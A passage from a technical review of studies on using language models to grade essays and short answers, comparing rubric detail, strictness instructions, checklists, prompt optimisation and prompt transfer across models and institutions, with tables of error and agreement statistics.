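*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, April 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of anchored score bands. Five open-weight models graded nearly 40,000 essays with two prompts. The short prompt gave only the score range and, for essays scored on several qualities, the names of those qualities. The long prompt added the full rubric, which describes each score. The ASAP 2.0 dataset has a single overall score from 1 to 6, while ELLIPSE has six sub-scores from 1 to 5 and DREsS has three.

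The table shows the mean shift from human scores, in points on those scales.

| Grader | ASAP 2.0, short | ASAP 2.0, full | ELLIPSE, short | ELLIPSE, full | DREsS, short | DREsS, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.66 | −0.44 | −1.04 | −1.16 | −0.64 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.39 | −0.05 | −0.66 | −0.83 | −0.19 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.62 | −0.34 | −1.06 | −1.04 | −0.39 | −0.60 |
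| GPT-OSS 20B | −1.45 | −1.11 | −1.39 | −1.27 | −1.11 | −1.29 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −1.47 | −0.68 | −1.57 | −1.49 | −1.33 | −1.49 |

Every average score was too low under both prompts, so there was no overall inflation for the score bands to correct. The full rubric raised all five graders' average scores and their agreement with people on ASAP 2.0, but lowered both on DREsS. The results for ELLIPSE were mixed.

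Kucia and colleagues suggest that a long rubric helps when the model gives one overall score, but that several sets of descriptions at once compete for the model's attention. This is possible, but the datasets also differ in their rubrics, students and human raters. Grading the same essays both ways would be a fairer test.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the study also gives results for each quality separately. On DREsS, the full rubric seems to have made the model harsher on all three qualities. Its content scores were on average 0.18 points too high with the short prompt and only 0.02 too high with the full rubric. Its scores for organisation and language fell by similar amounts, 0.16 and 0.12, but those were already too low, so only the content average improved. Even for content, the mean absolute error barely changed (0.73 to 0.72).

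Llama 3.1 70B also bunched its scores into a narrow part of the scale. On ASAP 2.0, the standard deviation of the human scores was 1.01. The model's was 0.72 with the short prompt and 0.91 with the full rubric, so the rubric's descriptions restored much of the missing spread. For grammar on ELLIPSE, however, the descriptions reduced the model's standard deviation from 0.54 to 0.37, compared with 0.69 for people.

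On ASAP 2.0, Llama's exact matches with human scores rose from 17.4% to 47.1%, but part of this gain probably came from the format of the scores. With the short prompt, 82.6% of Llama's scores didn't match the human ones. If they had all been whole numbers, the mean absolute error would have been at least 0.826, but it was 0.73. Llama must therefore have given some fractional scores, although the prompt asked for whole numbers.

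Llama was harshest on grammar and conventions such as spelling, which it scored about a point too low on ELLIPSE. With the short prompt, it scored cohesion only 0.12 points too low. The essays came from students learning English. Kucia and colleagues point out that human raters adjust for a writer's background, which their prompts didn't mention. Adding it would be easy to test.

### Other tests of score bands

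Few other experiments add score bands and compare the results with human grades, and they don't show that the bands reliably reduce inflation. *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) tested four models on 12,100 essays by learners of English, using no rubric, a 78-word rubric describing the scores, and a 375-word one. Either rubric raised agreement with experts for three of the models, and the short one did nearly as well as the long one. Scores from the fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, became more inflated as the rubric got longer, moving further from the experts' scores.

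In Corsi and colleagues' test, the university's full rubric increased Gemini 3 Flash's average error by 1.26 points and made almost no difference to the other two models. Claude did better when it had to choose a degree class, such as 60 to 69, before choosing a mark within it. Its best prompt included this step but no rubric. Choosing a band first may therefore help even when the prompt doesn't describe the bands.

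Outside essay grading, the average size of the bias in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity ratings, on a seven-point scale, fell from 0.21 points with the minimal prompt to 0.12 with the longest. However, the longest prompt added other material besides score descriptions.

The tone of a rubric can matter as much as whether there is one. *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs* compared three versions of the same rubric for history essays. On a 0 to 6 scale, positive wording produced scores 0.2 points above the human ones, while negative wording, which described what was lacking, produced scores 1.2 points below them. The original neutral wording was the most accurate.

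### Telling the grader to be strict

An instruction to be strict asks for lower scores without describing what any score means. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton had GPT-OSS-120B grade short explanations by four models, using a prompt that described five score levels and asked for reasons first. Its average scores for coherence were between 4.84 and 4.89 out of 5, so the described levels and the request for reasons had evidently not stopped the grader from giving nearly everything top marks. Adding three lines that told it to be harsh lowered the averages to between 3.63 and 4.50 and widened the spread. But Overton had no human scores for comparison, so the explanations may have deserved the original high scores.

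*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi et al., 2026) included human scores for two computer science exams, with two graders per student. Its strict instruction was to act as a harsh teaching assistant, award the minimum defensible score and "never give partial credit" for work that didn't run correctly. The rest of the prompt, including the rubric and a reference solution, stayed the same.

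On the first exam, which was worth 35 points, the instruction made all 17 open-weight models less accurate. Fourteen had an average error of at least 8 points, and three of those gave almost every student zero. On the second exam, it made ten models less accurate and seven more accurate. The results differed because 15 of the 17 models had graded the second exam too generously with the neutral prompt, so lowering their scores often made them more accurate.

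The wording of the rules did more damage than the harsh tone. When Habibullah and colleagues replaced "harsh" with "fair" but kept the two rules about withholding credit, Mistral Small 24B still gave almost everyone zero. The ban on partial credit alone made two of the three models tested stop grading. It also contradicted the rubric, which awarded partial credit.

The large commercial models did better, but the instruction didn't help them. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points on the first exam and from 3.54 to 3.70 on the second. A milder instruction in Corsi and colleagues' study, which told the models not to bunch their marks in the middle, improved none of them. Claude's and GPT's marks, already too low, fell further.

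The effect of telling a grader to be lenient is just as unpredictable. On the first computer science exam, GPT-5.4 had been too harsh by 4.45 points, and a lenient instruction reduced its average error from 4.69 to 2.69. On the second exam, the same instruction increased its error from 4.30 to 8.30.

Removing the reference solution raised scores more clearly. Gemini Flash-Lite's scores went from 1.78 points too low to 3.30 points too high on the first exam. Lin's graders also gave higher scores without the official answer. Essays rarely have a single right answer, so the nearest equivalent to a reference solution is probably a set of graded examples.

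Asking for a justification first could have a similar effect to a strict instruction, since it made GPT-4 harsher on flawed dialogues, but none of these essay studies tested it separately. If a grader is already too harsh, lower scores would make its error worse. Checking whether a grader is too harsh or too lenient requires a sample of human-graded essays, and anyone who has that sample can subtract the bias directly.

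## One rubric, separate criteria or an optimised prompt: RAND's comparison

Subtracting a grader's average bias doesn't fix its disagreements with people over particular texts. One popular way to reduce these is to split the grade into many small judgements, often listed as bullet points, and combine the results. Another is to have software rewrite the prompt. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research institute RAND, compared both approaches with a plain prompt that contained the whole rubric. The plain prompt usually came closest to the expert scores. Splitting the rubric helped mainly when smaller models had to check an answer against a list of specific points.

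### The case for many small judgements

*Making LLM Graders Consistent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes having a model devise a dozen or two criteria and using the same ones for every text. The model scores the text on each criterion from 1 to 10, ideally in separate calls, and the grade is the average. For a poem, the criteria might include a strong opening and an ending that works. The average should vary less than the individual scores, which may be noisy.

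Malaquias et al. (2026) give a second argument in *Prosa*, a benchmark of chats in Brazilian Portuguese. A single overall score makes the grader weigh many qualities at once, while a pass or fail on one criterion is a simpler judgement.

How much averaging helps depends on whether the errors are independent. If each of *n* scores has an error variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

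$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1 + (n-1)\rho)}{n}$$

Suppose σ is 10 points and there are 12 criteria. The standard deviation of the average falls to 2.9 points if the errors are independent, but only to 7.4 if ρ is 0.5. Doubling the criteria to 24 then lowers it only to 7.2, and no number of criteria lowers it below about 7.1.

If each criterion has its own call, the random variation in the scores is independent, because no call sees another's output. So the post is right that the average of these scores will be more consistent than one overall score, provided each is about as noisy as the overall score. But asking for the overall score 12 times and averaging would reduce the noise just as much, with the same number of calls.

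Errors relative to human scores are much less likely to be independent. A model that misses a poem's irony will probably mark the poem down on most criteria, and averaging those scores won't remove the mistake.

The post also argues that the choice of criteria affects accuracy but hardly matters for consistency. This is mostly true, which makes consistency weak evidence of accuracy. For example, a grader would rarely change its answer about whether a poem has a title. Criteria like that make the average steadier but shrink the differences between good and bad poems, so the scores may be no better for distinguishing them.

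### Checklists

A checklist turns each criterion into one or more yes-or-no questions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *CheckEval* that checklists raised the average agreement between grader models by 0.45 and reduced the variance of the scores.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions, reports a similar gain. When a fixed checklist replaced scores for a few abstract qualities, the rank correlation between graders rose from 0.35 to 0.82. The checklist items specify what an answer must mention, acknowledge or avoid, so they give the grader much of what a reference answer would. The gain may come from that information rather than from splitting the judgement. *OpenBioRQ* didn't test agreement with human experts.

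Evaluators in *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, also agreed more on checklists than on rubric scores. The correlation between pairs of evaluators was 0.52 for the share of checklist items met and 0.29 for the rubric scores.

Some of the apparent advantage of yes-or-no items comes from how agreement is measured. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports a macro F1 between graders and people of 0.72 to 0.76 with two labels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three, and concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish answers. But random guessing would score about 0.50 with two equally common labels and 0.33 with three, so much of the 20-point gap could come from the number of labels.

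*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) tested model-written checklists, most of them about five questions long. Using the checklists selectively tended to help when graders chose between two answers, but helped less consistently when graders scored one answer at a time.

### One call or many

Presenting a rubric as a list of sub-criteria doesn't seem to help by itself. Han and Kim gave five graders a rubric for news summaries, once in its original form and once as a list, and asked for a single score each time. With the list, agreement among the graders (alpha) fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.556. The rank correlation with experts fell from 0.501 to 0.480, a change that could be due to chance. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, the list made no difference to agreement with people.

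Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) also tested separate scores in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. In one task, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B judged how well a response followed instructions, either by giving one overall score or by answering a yes-or-no question about each requirement. The table shows Kendall's tau between the models' scores and human scores.

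| Grader | One overall score | All questions in one call | One question per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.536 | 0.167 | 0.464 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.470 | 0.166 | 0.445 |

When one call contained all the questions, the graders leaned heavily towards "yes". Asking each question in a separate call mostly fixed this (separate calls also reduced the halo effect in Sunkavalli's essay audit), but didn't beat the overall score. The comparison isn't quite even, since the overall scores were checked against people's overall scores and the checklists against people's checklists.

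On one of the three essay tasks, GPT-4o's separate scores agreed with people better than its overall score did for most criteria, but on the other two they agreed less well for every criterion. Adding background information and three graded examples to the separate prompts raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on every criterion in all three tasks.

Huynh and colleagues suspect that the way of combining the answers also hurt the checklists. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so every requirement has the same weight. A response that ignores the main request but meets four minor ones would score 80%.

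### RAND's five methods

Dev and colleagues turned rubrics that experts had already used into grading prompts in five ways. The last column shows whether the prompts asked for reasons, where the report specifies this.

| Method | What the grader receives | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | The task, the text and a description of every score, in one call | With the grade, order not stated |
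| Metaprompting | A longer rubric that another model wrote from the original | After the score, in the essay prompt |
| List of items | One item per call, marked 0 or 1, with the marks added up | Not stated |
| Criteria decomposition | Criteria and subcriteria with their own score levels, combined using weights | Not stated |
| Prompt optimisation | A prompt that a program called DSPy revised repeatedly to reduce errors | None, in the essay prompt |

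So the methods differ in whether and when the grader gives reasons, and also in how they present the rubric. The study doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

The graders were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, partly because of their cost and partly because many don't allow a temperature of zero. They ran each method once, at temperature zero, so the results measure accuracy but don't test the LessWrong claim about consistency.

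Experts had graded all four benchmarks. The comparison used 235 school essays from PERSUADE, scored from 1 to 6, and 596 responses to harmful requests from HarmBench, scored from 0 (no help) to 3 (full help). BioTAQ has 48 answers to questions about biology techniques, and TwistDNA has logs of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier. The table shows the mean absolute error as a share of the scale, averaged over the five graders. Dev and colleagues used criteria decomposition on the first two benchmarks and the list of items on the others, so one column covers both methods.

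| Benchmark | Single rubric | Split rubric | Metaprompting | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.129 | 0.156 (decomposition) | 0.135 | 0.258 |
| HarmBench | 0.119 | 0.257 (decomposition) | 0.454 | 0.205 |
| BioTAQ | 0.168 | 0.146 (list) | 0.182 | 0.215 |
| TwistDNA | 0.058 | 0.092 (list) | 0.117 | 0.190 |

The single rubric had the lowest or joint-lowest error in 15 of the 20 combinations of grader and benchmark. Its error of 0.129 on the essays is roughly two-thirds of a point on the six-point scale. Absolute errors can't show whether any method inflated scores. Dev and colleagues chart the bias separately but don't use it in their conclusions.

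### What the 9 to 25 points compare

According to RAND's summary, the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. But the baseline graders were weaker models using the same rubric, so the reduction doesn't show that describing every score helps.

On HarmBench, the baseline was Prometheus 1, an older 13-billion-parameter model trained to grade. Its error was 0.346, compared with 0.098 for GPT-4.1. On TwistDNA, the baseline was GPT-4.1 nano, whose error was 0.129, compared with 0.038 for GPT-4.1. Prometheus also had extra instructions, including one to write a sentence of feedback before the score, but Dev and colleagues attribute its poor results mainly to its old underlying model.

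The 9 to 25 points therefore measure the benefit of a better grader. The study never tested removing only the score descriptions, so it can't show how much they contribute.

Three administrative assistants graded 141 of the essays with the same single rubric as GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1's error was about 3 points lower than theirs. On BioTAQ, GPT-4.1's error was 1.5 points lower than that of three research assistants without advanced biology training, but this difference could be due to chance. Grading 47 essays cost about $300 with a person and $0.19 with GPT-4.1.

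### Why splitting the rubric added errors

For criteria decomposition, the model o4-mini divided each rubric into criteria and subcriteria. A program then chose weights that gave the lowest error on 85 synthetic examples. The essay version printed in the report has four subcriteria with these weights:

| Subcriterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Structure and coherence | 0.49 |
| Critical thinking and point of view | 0.28 |
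| Use of evidence | 0.15 |
| Language and mechanics | 0.08 |

The experts' rubric has no such weights and gives each score a single description covering argument, organisation and language. With these weights, a three-level drop on structure lowers an essay's score by about 1.5 points, while the same drop on language lowers it by only 0.25. An expert would probably take off more than that if poor grammar made an essay hard to read.

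Splitting the rubric into separate criteria also added a requirement for evidence from source texts. The original rubric calls for "examples, reasons, and other evidence", and RAND told the administrative assistants that the essays didn't need evidence from source texts. A grader that applied the new wording literally would mark down good essays for leaving it out. The criterion has a weight of 0.15, so this can explain only part of the extra error, but it is a good reason to compare a rewritten rubric with the original line by line. Dev and colleagues had a person review the new criteria, and the reviewer made no changes.

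Decomposition did even worse on HarmBench, where it more than doubled the average error. Two things might explain this, though Dev and colleagues tested neither. First, the original rubric has several conditions that rule out a response. For example, if the request was for code, a response without any code doesn't count. A weighted average can't easily express a rule like this, because a response that fails one condition still earns points for the others. Second, the human scores were sums of three yes-or-no votes, which should often be 0 or 3, while averages of several subscores tend to fall in between.

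### When itemised lists help

BioTAQ suits a list much better. Each question comes with 1 to 22 specific points that the answer should contain, and each point is worth one mark. These are the errors for each grader:

| Grader | Single rubric | List of items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
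| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |

The list helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models, unlike larger ones, struggle with many criteria in one prompt. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance, though the 0.108 fall in Haiku's error probably isn't.

The list also tended to have lower error on questions with more items. The variance formula predicts this if mistakes on different items are at least partly independent, since a wrong mark on one of 20 items affects the score less than a wrong mark on one of three. But each of the longest lists belonged to a single question, so the trend among them is weak evidence.

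On TwistDNA, the list made all five graders less accurate. The results may differ because of how the experts graded. In BioTAQ, the human score is a sum of separate marks, so adding up the model's marks follows the same procedure. TwistDNA's score from 0 to 6 measures how well the agent completed its task, which may depend on how the steps fit together.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) also calculated human totals by adding up scores on individual criteria. Across its eight tasks in economics and medical education, replacing one human rater with the best language model didn't lower the group's agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. The total score smoothed out differences on individual criteria. People who already score each criterion therefore have a better reason to give a model their list of criteria than people who assign one overall grade.

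### Prompts that models write

In metaprompting, a model expands the original rubric into a longer one with an expert persona, decision rules and worked examples. The expanded essay rubric that RAND prints contradicts itself. It has the model rate five qualities from 1 to 6 and gives rules for turning the ratings into a final score. An essay rated 3 on every quality fits none of the rules, because a final score of 3 requires at least one rating of 2. A final score of 2 requires at least one rating of 1, but under another rule any rating of 1 makes the final score 1.

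Despite this, metaprompting did almost as well as the single rubric on essays. The graders evidently didn't apply the rules literally. That helped here, but it also means that adding precise rules to a prompt doesn't guarantee that a grader will follow them.

Prompt optimisation tests many versions of a prompt and keeps the one with the lowest error. This risks overfitting, or choosing a prompt that suits the test examples but not new ones. Suppose an optimiser compares 20 equally good prompts with a true error of 0.130, and the sample is small enough that each measured error has an independent standard error of 0.010. By luck alone, the best prompt will appear to have an error of about 0.111. On new texts, its error will return to 0.130.

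Luck of this kind makes the chosen prompt look better than it is, but doesn't make it worse than the others. RAND's optimised prompts were often worse, so there must have been a further problem. For example, GPT-4o's error on essays rose from 0.119 with the single rubric to 0.333 with the optimised prompt.

Dev and colleagues think the cause was their synthetic data, which they used because expert-graded examples are scarce. GPT-4.1 wrote responses to fit a particular score, and o4-mini graded them. The program kept a response only if o4-mini's score matched the intended one and the response wasn't too similar to an existing one. An expert then checked the labels for errors. This filter removes many of the borderline cases that make real grading difficult. It also favours responses that fit the two models' shared standard for a score, which may differ from the experts' standard.

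Criteria decomposition was also tested on synthetic essays, which made its error look lower than it was on real ones. With two criteria, each split into three subcriteria, the error rose from 0.090 on synthetic essays to 0.142 on real ones for GPT-4.1 mini, from 0.109 to 0.167 for GPT-4o mini, and from 0.110 to 0.180 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The report's optimised essay prompt is more obviously flawed, because it tells the grader to score from 1 to 4 although the experts scored from 1 to 6. An essay that deserves a 6 can therefore get at most a 4. The prompt also drops the description of each score and forbids any commentary, and its four example essays all have scores of 3 or 4. A validation set with enough essays at 5 and 6 should have ruled this prompt out.

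Overfitting may not explain all the failures. On TwistDNA, four of the five graders had exactly the same error with the optimised prompt, 0.188, and their differences from the baseline had the same standard error to four decimal places. These four almost certainly gave the same scores, perhaps one fixed score for every log. Metaprompting produced a similar pattern on HarmBench, where four graders had errors of 0.436 or 0.437. Either the prompts led very different models to the same answer, or the program misread the models' output. Counting how often each score appeared would help distinguish these problems from ordinary grading mistakes.

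## Moving a prompt to another model, subject or institution

RAND's optimised prompts failed on real examples of the task they were optimised for. A prompt that does well on real examples may still fail with a different model, subject or university. In three studies from 2025 and 2026, the best wording depended on the model, and in one of them it seemed to depend on the university too. On average, clearer instructions and score descriptions helped models from four providers, but each task needed its own instructions and descriptions.

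### Three kinds of failure

Suppose a school writes a grading prompt that produces scores closer to its teachers' scores than the old prompt did, and three other schools copy it.

| School | Correlation, old prompt | Correlation, new prompt | Mean shift, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0 |
| C | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.70 | +8 |

At school B the old prompt is now better than the new one, so the school needs a different prompt. At school C the new prompt is still better, but the gain has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.01 and may not be worth the extra tokens. At school D the gain is unchanged, but the severity of the grading has changed and scores are 8 points too high. The school can correct this by grading a sample by hand and subtracting the 8 points.

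### Twenty-seven prompts at three universities

In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (2026), Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 153 psychology essays, about 50 from each of three UK universities. (The group appears to have estimated its correction for severity on the same essays.) They varied three dimensions of the prompt, with three levels each, and tested all 27 combinations on every model.

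| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria specificity | No criteria | Short descriptions of the grade boundaries | The assignment's full rubric |
| Calibration | None | How marks are distributed, such as the share of Firsts (the top class) | The same, plus a warning that language models bunch their marks |
| Scoring strategy | Mark directly | Assess substance, evidence and clarity separately, then give one mark | Choose a grade band, weigh the evidence for and against it, then give a mark within it |

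"Calibration" here means telling the model about the distribution of marks, not adjusting the marks afterwards.

The second and third scoring strategies put an assessment before the mark, so they resemble justify-first prompts, but the paper doesn't specify whether the models had to write the assessment out. Each strategy also adds either separate criteria or a choice of band, and no prompt simply asked for reasons, so differences between the strategies don't isolate the effect of a justification.

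For each model, Corsi and colleagues calculated the root mean squared error (RMSE) of all 27 prompts, then the share of the variation between prompts that each dimension explained:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{dimension}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

*SS* is a sum of squared differences from the average RMSE. The table shows the statistically significant shares, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Criteria specificity | Calibration | Scoring strategy |
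|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% (29 to 78) | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 35% (8 to 60) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 24% (3 to 48) | 32% (6 to 56) |

Each dimension's share would average about 8% even if no dimension had any effect, because each accounts for 2 of the 26 degrees of freedom. The intervals for GPT and Claude reach down to about that level. The shares also don't show which level worked best or how much the prompt mattered overall. In a separate analysis of individual marks, the prompt explained 2.0% of the variation for Gemini and only 0.4% for GPT, so the 35% explained by scoring strategy is a share of a small effect.

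The best and worst results at each university came from different models:

| University | Result | Model | Criteria | Calibration | Strategy | RMSE | RMSE if every essay gets the average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Gemini | Full rubric | Distribution and warning | Direct | 5.84 | 6.95 |
| A | Worst | Claude | None | None | Direct | 10.94 | 6.95 |
| B | Best | GPT | Full rubric | None | Band first | 9.74 | 11.44 |
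| B | Worst | Gemini | Full rubric | Distribution | Direct | 13.89 | 11.44 |
| C | Best | Gemini | None | Distribution and warning | Direct | 6.40 | 7.02 |
| C | Worst | Claude | None | None | Separate qualities | 10.19 | 7.02 |

Gemini did best with the full rubric at university A and with no criteria at university C. At university B, it produced the worst result of all with a prompt that had the same design as its best one at A, except for the missing warning about bunched marks.

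The worst combinations had a higher RMSE than giving every essay the average mark. Corsi and colleagues conclude that a bad prompt destroys information about quality, but a high RMSE could also come from harsh marks that still rank the essays correctly.

The gaps between the best and worst prompts are also overstated, as the paper acknowledges, because those prompts were chosen using the same essays on which the gaps were measured. With about 50 essays per university, an RMSE near 6 has a standard error of roughly 0.6, so the best prompt at university C may be no more accurate than giving every essay the average mark. The paper doesn't report the error of each university's best prompt at the other two, which would test transfer directly.

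### Fifty-eight ways to ask for a score

Changes to a prompt can matter even when they are much smaller than adding a rubric. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested 58 short score-only prompts that meant nearly the same thing. The task was to rate the research quality of 2,780 health and life science articles from 1 to 4, using only the title and abstract. The human scores came from one researcher, who applied the official guidelines of the UK's national research assessment.

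Gemma 3 27B ran every prompt ten times on every article, about 1.6 million queries in all. (The paper gives 1.7 million, apparently because of two transposed digits in its article count.) The table shows rank correlations between Gemma's average scores and the human scores.

| Wording | Ten runs of one prompt | Ten runs over several prompts | Scores that changed between runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
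| Lists the four scores | 0.348 | 0.373 | 3.1 |
| Also allows a value in between | 0.377 | 0.387 | 29.3 |
| Lists the four scores and mentions the title and abstract (eight versions) | 0.167 to 0.229 | 0.176 to 0.279 | 0.6 to 1.4 |

Telling Gemma that it was judging from a title and abstract, which was true, made its scores much less useful. For GPT-4.1-mini, the same phrase gave the best results, and allowing fractional scores gave worse ones. (The paper's abstract calls this model ChatGPT 4o-mini, but the methods section calls it GPT-4.1-mini.) Across the 58 prompts, those that worked better for Gemma tended to work worse for GPT (correlation −0.68).

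A few features of the wording probably account for most of the 58 reversals, since 26 of the prompts contain the phrase about the title and abstract.

The number of runs may also account for some of it. Gemma gave nearly every article a 3, so its average over ten runs could separate articles only when some runs gave a different score. Different scores were common when the prompt allowed fractions and rarer when it included the phrase about the title and abstract. The researchers ran each prompt only once on GPT, so variation between runs couldn't help it in the same way. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation with Gemma's results was still −0.60 when they calculated a mean score from GPT's token probabilities, which captures much of what repeated runs would. Why GPT did better with the phrase remains unexplained.

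For the other models, there was no such reversal. Llama 4 Scout was extremely sensitive to the wording, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which reason before they answer, were much less so. For all of them, averaging the scores from all 58 prompts beat even the best single prompt:

| Grader | Worst prompt | Average prompt | Best prompt | All 58 averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.322 | 0.400 | 0.448 | 0.523 |
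| Qwen3 32B | 0.210 | 0.281 | 0.326 | 0.433 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.185 | 0.224 | 0.257 | 0.417 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.027 | 0.186 | 0.403 | 0.446 |
| Magistral | 0.013 | 0.081 | 0.206 | 0.286 |

This comparison favors averaging, which used 58 queries per article while the alternative used one. The Gemma comparison is fairer because both methods used ten queries. In that comparison, mixing wordings within a group raised the correlation by about 0.03 on average and beat the best single wording in 11 of 15 groups.

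Varied prompts can do better than repeated runs because each wording adds its own error. Write $\sigma_p^2$ for the variance of the errors specific to a wording and $\sigma_e^2$ for the variance between runs. With *m* wordings and *k* runs of each, these two sources leave an error variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{mk}$$

Suppose the variance in scores is 20 between prompts and 10 between runs of the same prompt. Averaging ten runs of one prompt leaves a variance of 20 + 10/10 = 21, while averaging one run of each of ten prompts leaves 20/10 + 10/10 = 3.

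Someone with no human scores can't tell which wording is best, so averaging across prompts is the safer strategy. But averaging doesn't fix a flaw that all the prompts share. Combining the prompts that mentioned the title and abstract never got Gemma above 0.279, well below its result with a plain list of scores. Gemma also never gave a 1 in any run, so no average of its scores could be as low as 1.

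### Security verdicts

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) is the third study to find that the best prompt depends on the model. In it, 37 models gave yes-or-no verdicts on the output of other models, for example on whether an answer encouraged harm, revealed personal information or matched a reference. The study used 534 examples, which one person had labelled, and five prompts.

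Two of the prompts differed only in whether the verdict or the explanation came first, so comparing them isolates the effect of order. The verdict-first prompt did slightly worse on average, especially with smaller models. However, the comparison used only about 30 examples per category, and Macocco and colleagues found the opposite with short texts.

Biskupski and Kleber then tested the 12 best models on all the examples with three explanation-first prompts: a basic one, one with detailed rules, and one that added worked examples to those rules. Most models with at least 32 billion parameters did best with the longer prompts. GPT-4o reached the highest score, an F1 of 0.96, with the worked examples. Smaller open models, as well as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, generally did better with one of the two shorter prompts, though Qwen2.5 14B was an exception.

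The paper calls the prompt with worked examples "chain of thought", which could mislead someone choosing a prompt. All three prompts ask for an explanation before the verdict, so the result is about the effect of rules and examples, not of asking for an explanation.

Longer prompts also led some models to break the required output format. On one category, models with 32 billion parameters or fewer did so in 15% to 26% of cases when the prompt included examples. A developer who moves a long prompt to a smaller model may therefore lose some verdicts.

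Measuring consistency did not reveal any of this. Over five runs at a temperature of zero, each combination of model and prompt gave the same verdict at least 95% of the time, and the choice of prompt hardly affected that figure.

In a test outside grading, a prompt's success on one model was a poor predictor of how it would do on others. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), researchers optimised prompts for seven models and tried each on seven others. Accuracy on chess puzzles rose in 31 of the 49 pairings and fell in 16. The prompt that most improved accuracy on its own model reduced it on five of the seven others.

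### The same rules on different questions

Often only part of the gain carries over when the same model grades a new question. *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied this with ten short-answer questions. Qwen3.5-9B used a set of general rules to write a rubric for a question, then graded answers with that rubric. GPT-5.4 then examined the grading errors and revised the general rules without mentioning the question's content.

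When the researchers applied the rules learned on one question to another, 62% to 76% of the transfers improved on the starting rules. But few did as well as rules learned on the new question itself: 27% when the starting rules were a detailed five-step procedure, and 3% when they were a one-sentence instruction. The detailed start also tended to produce weaker results on the question the rules were learned on, so its transferred rules had weaker results to match.

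The value of an ordinary rubric varied just as much from question to question. Adding the experts' rubric raised quadratic-weighted kappa by 0.211 on one question and lowered it by 0.080 on another. The grader did at least slightly better without a rubric on four of the ten questions.

Rules that suit most tasks can fail on a particular one. One question called for an overall judgement of how critical a stance the student took, but two of the three starting procedures told the model to list key elements and count them. For one of these two, optimisation made the definitions stricter, and the grader went from too generous to too harsh. Answers that deserved a 0 but got a 1 fell from 51 to 9, while answers that deserved a 1 but got a 0 rose from 11 to 82.

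### Severity on two exams

The same model, with the same prompt design, can grade more harshly than humans on one exam and more leniently on another. Habibullah and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on two exams from the same university. On the computer vision exam, it gave an average score of 19.8, while the human average was 25.3. On the machine learning exam, it gave an average of 40.5, while the human average was 30.9. Subtracting the bias measured on one exam would therefore have moved the model's average on the other further from the human average.

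The strict instruction helped some models on the machine learning exam by offsetting their generosity. An instruction that lowers every score by *d* points reduces a grader's bias only if the grader was too generous by more than half of *d*. On the computer vision exam, no model was more than 1.68 points too generous with the neutral prompt, so there was little generosity to offset.

The ranking of the graders changed as well. Across the 17 open-weight models, the correlation between their errors on the two exams was −0.07. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was the least accurate on the computer vision exam and tied for the most accurate on the other exam.

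### A clearer codebook for four models

The best evidence that an improved prompt can work across models comes from Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*. They started with the written guidelines (codebooks) that human raters had used for eight grading tasks. Many were vague, with descriptions such as "mostly complex with minor areas lacking depth".

To find out what the raters might have meant, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 grade each text 16 times and kept the reasoning from the first run that matched the human score. A language model then turned these examples into step-by-step instructions and used the most typical criticisms at each score to write fuller descriptions of the levels. DeepSeek-R1 may have reached the same scores as the raters for different reasons, but its reasoning only had to produce useful guidelines.

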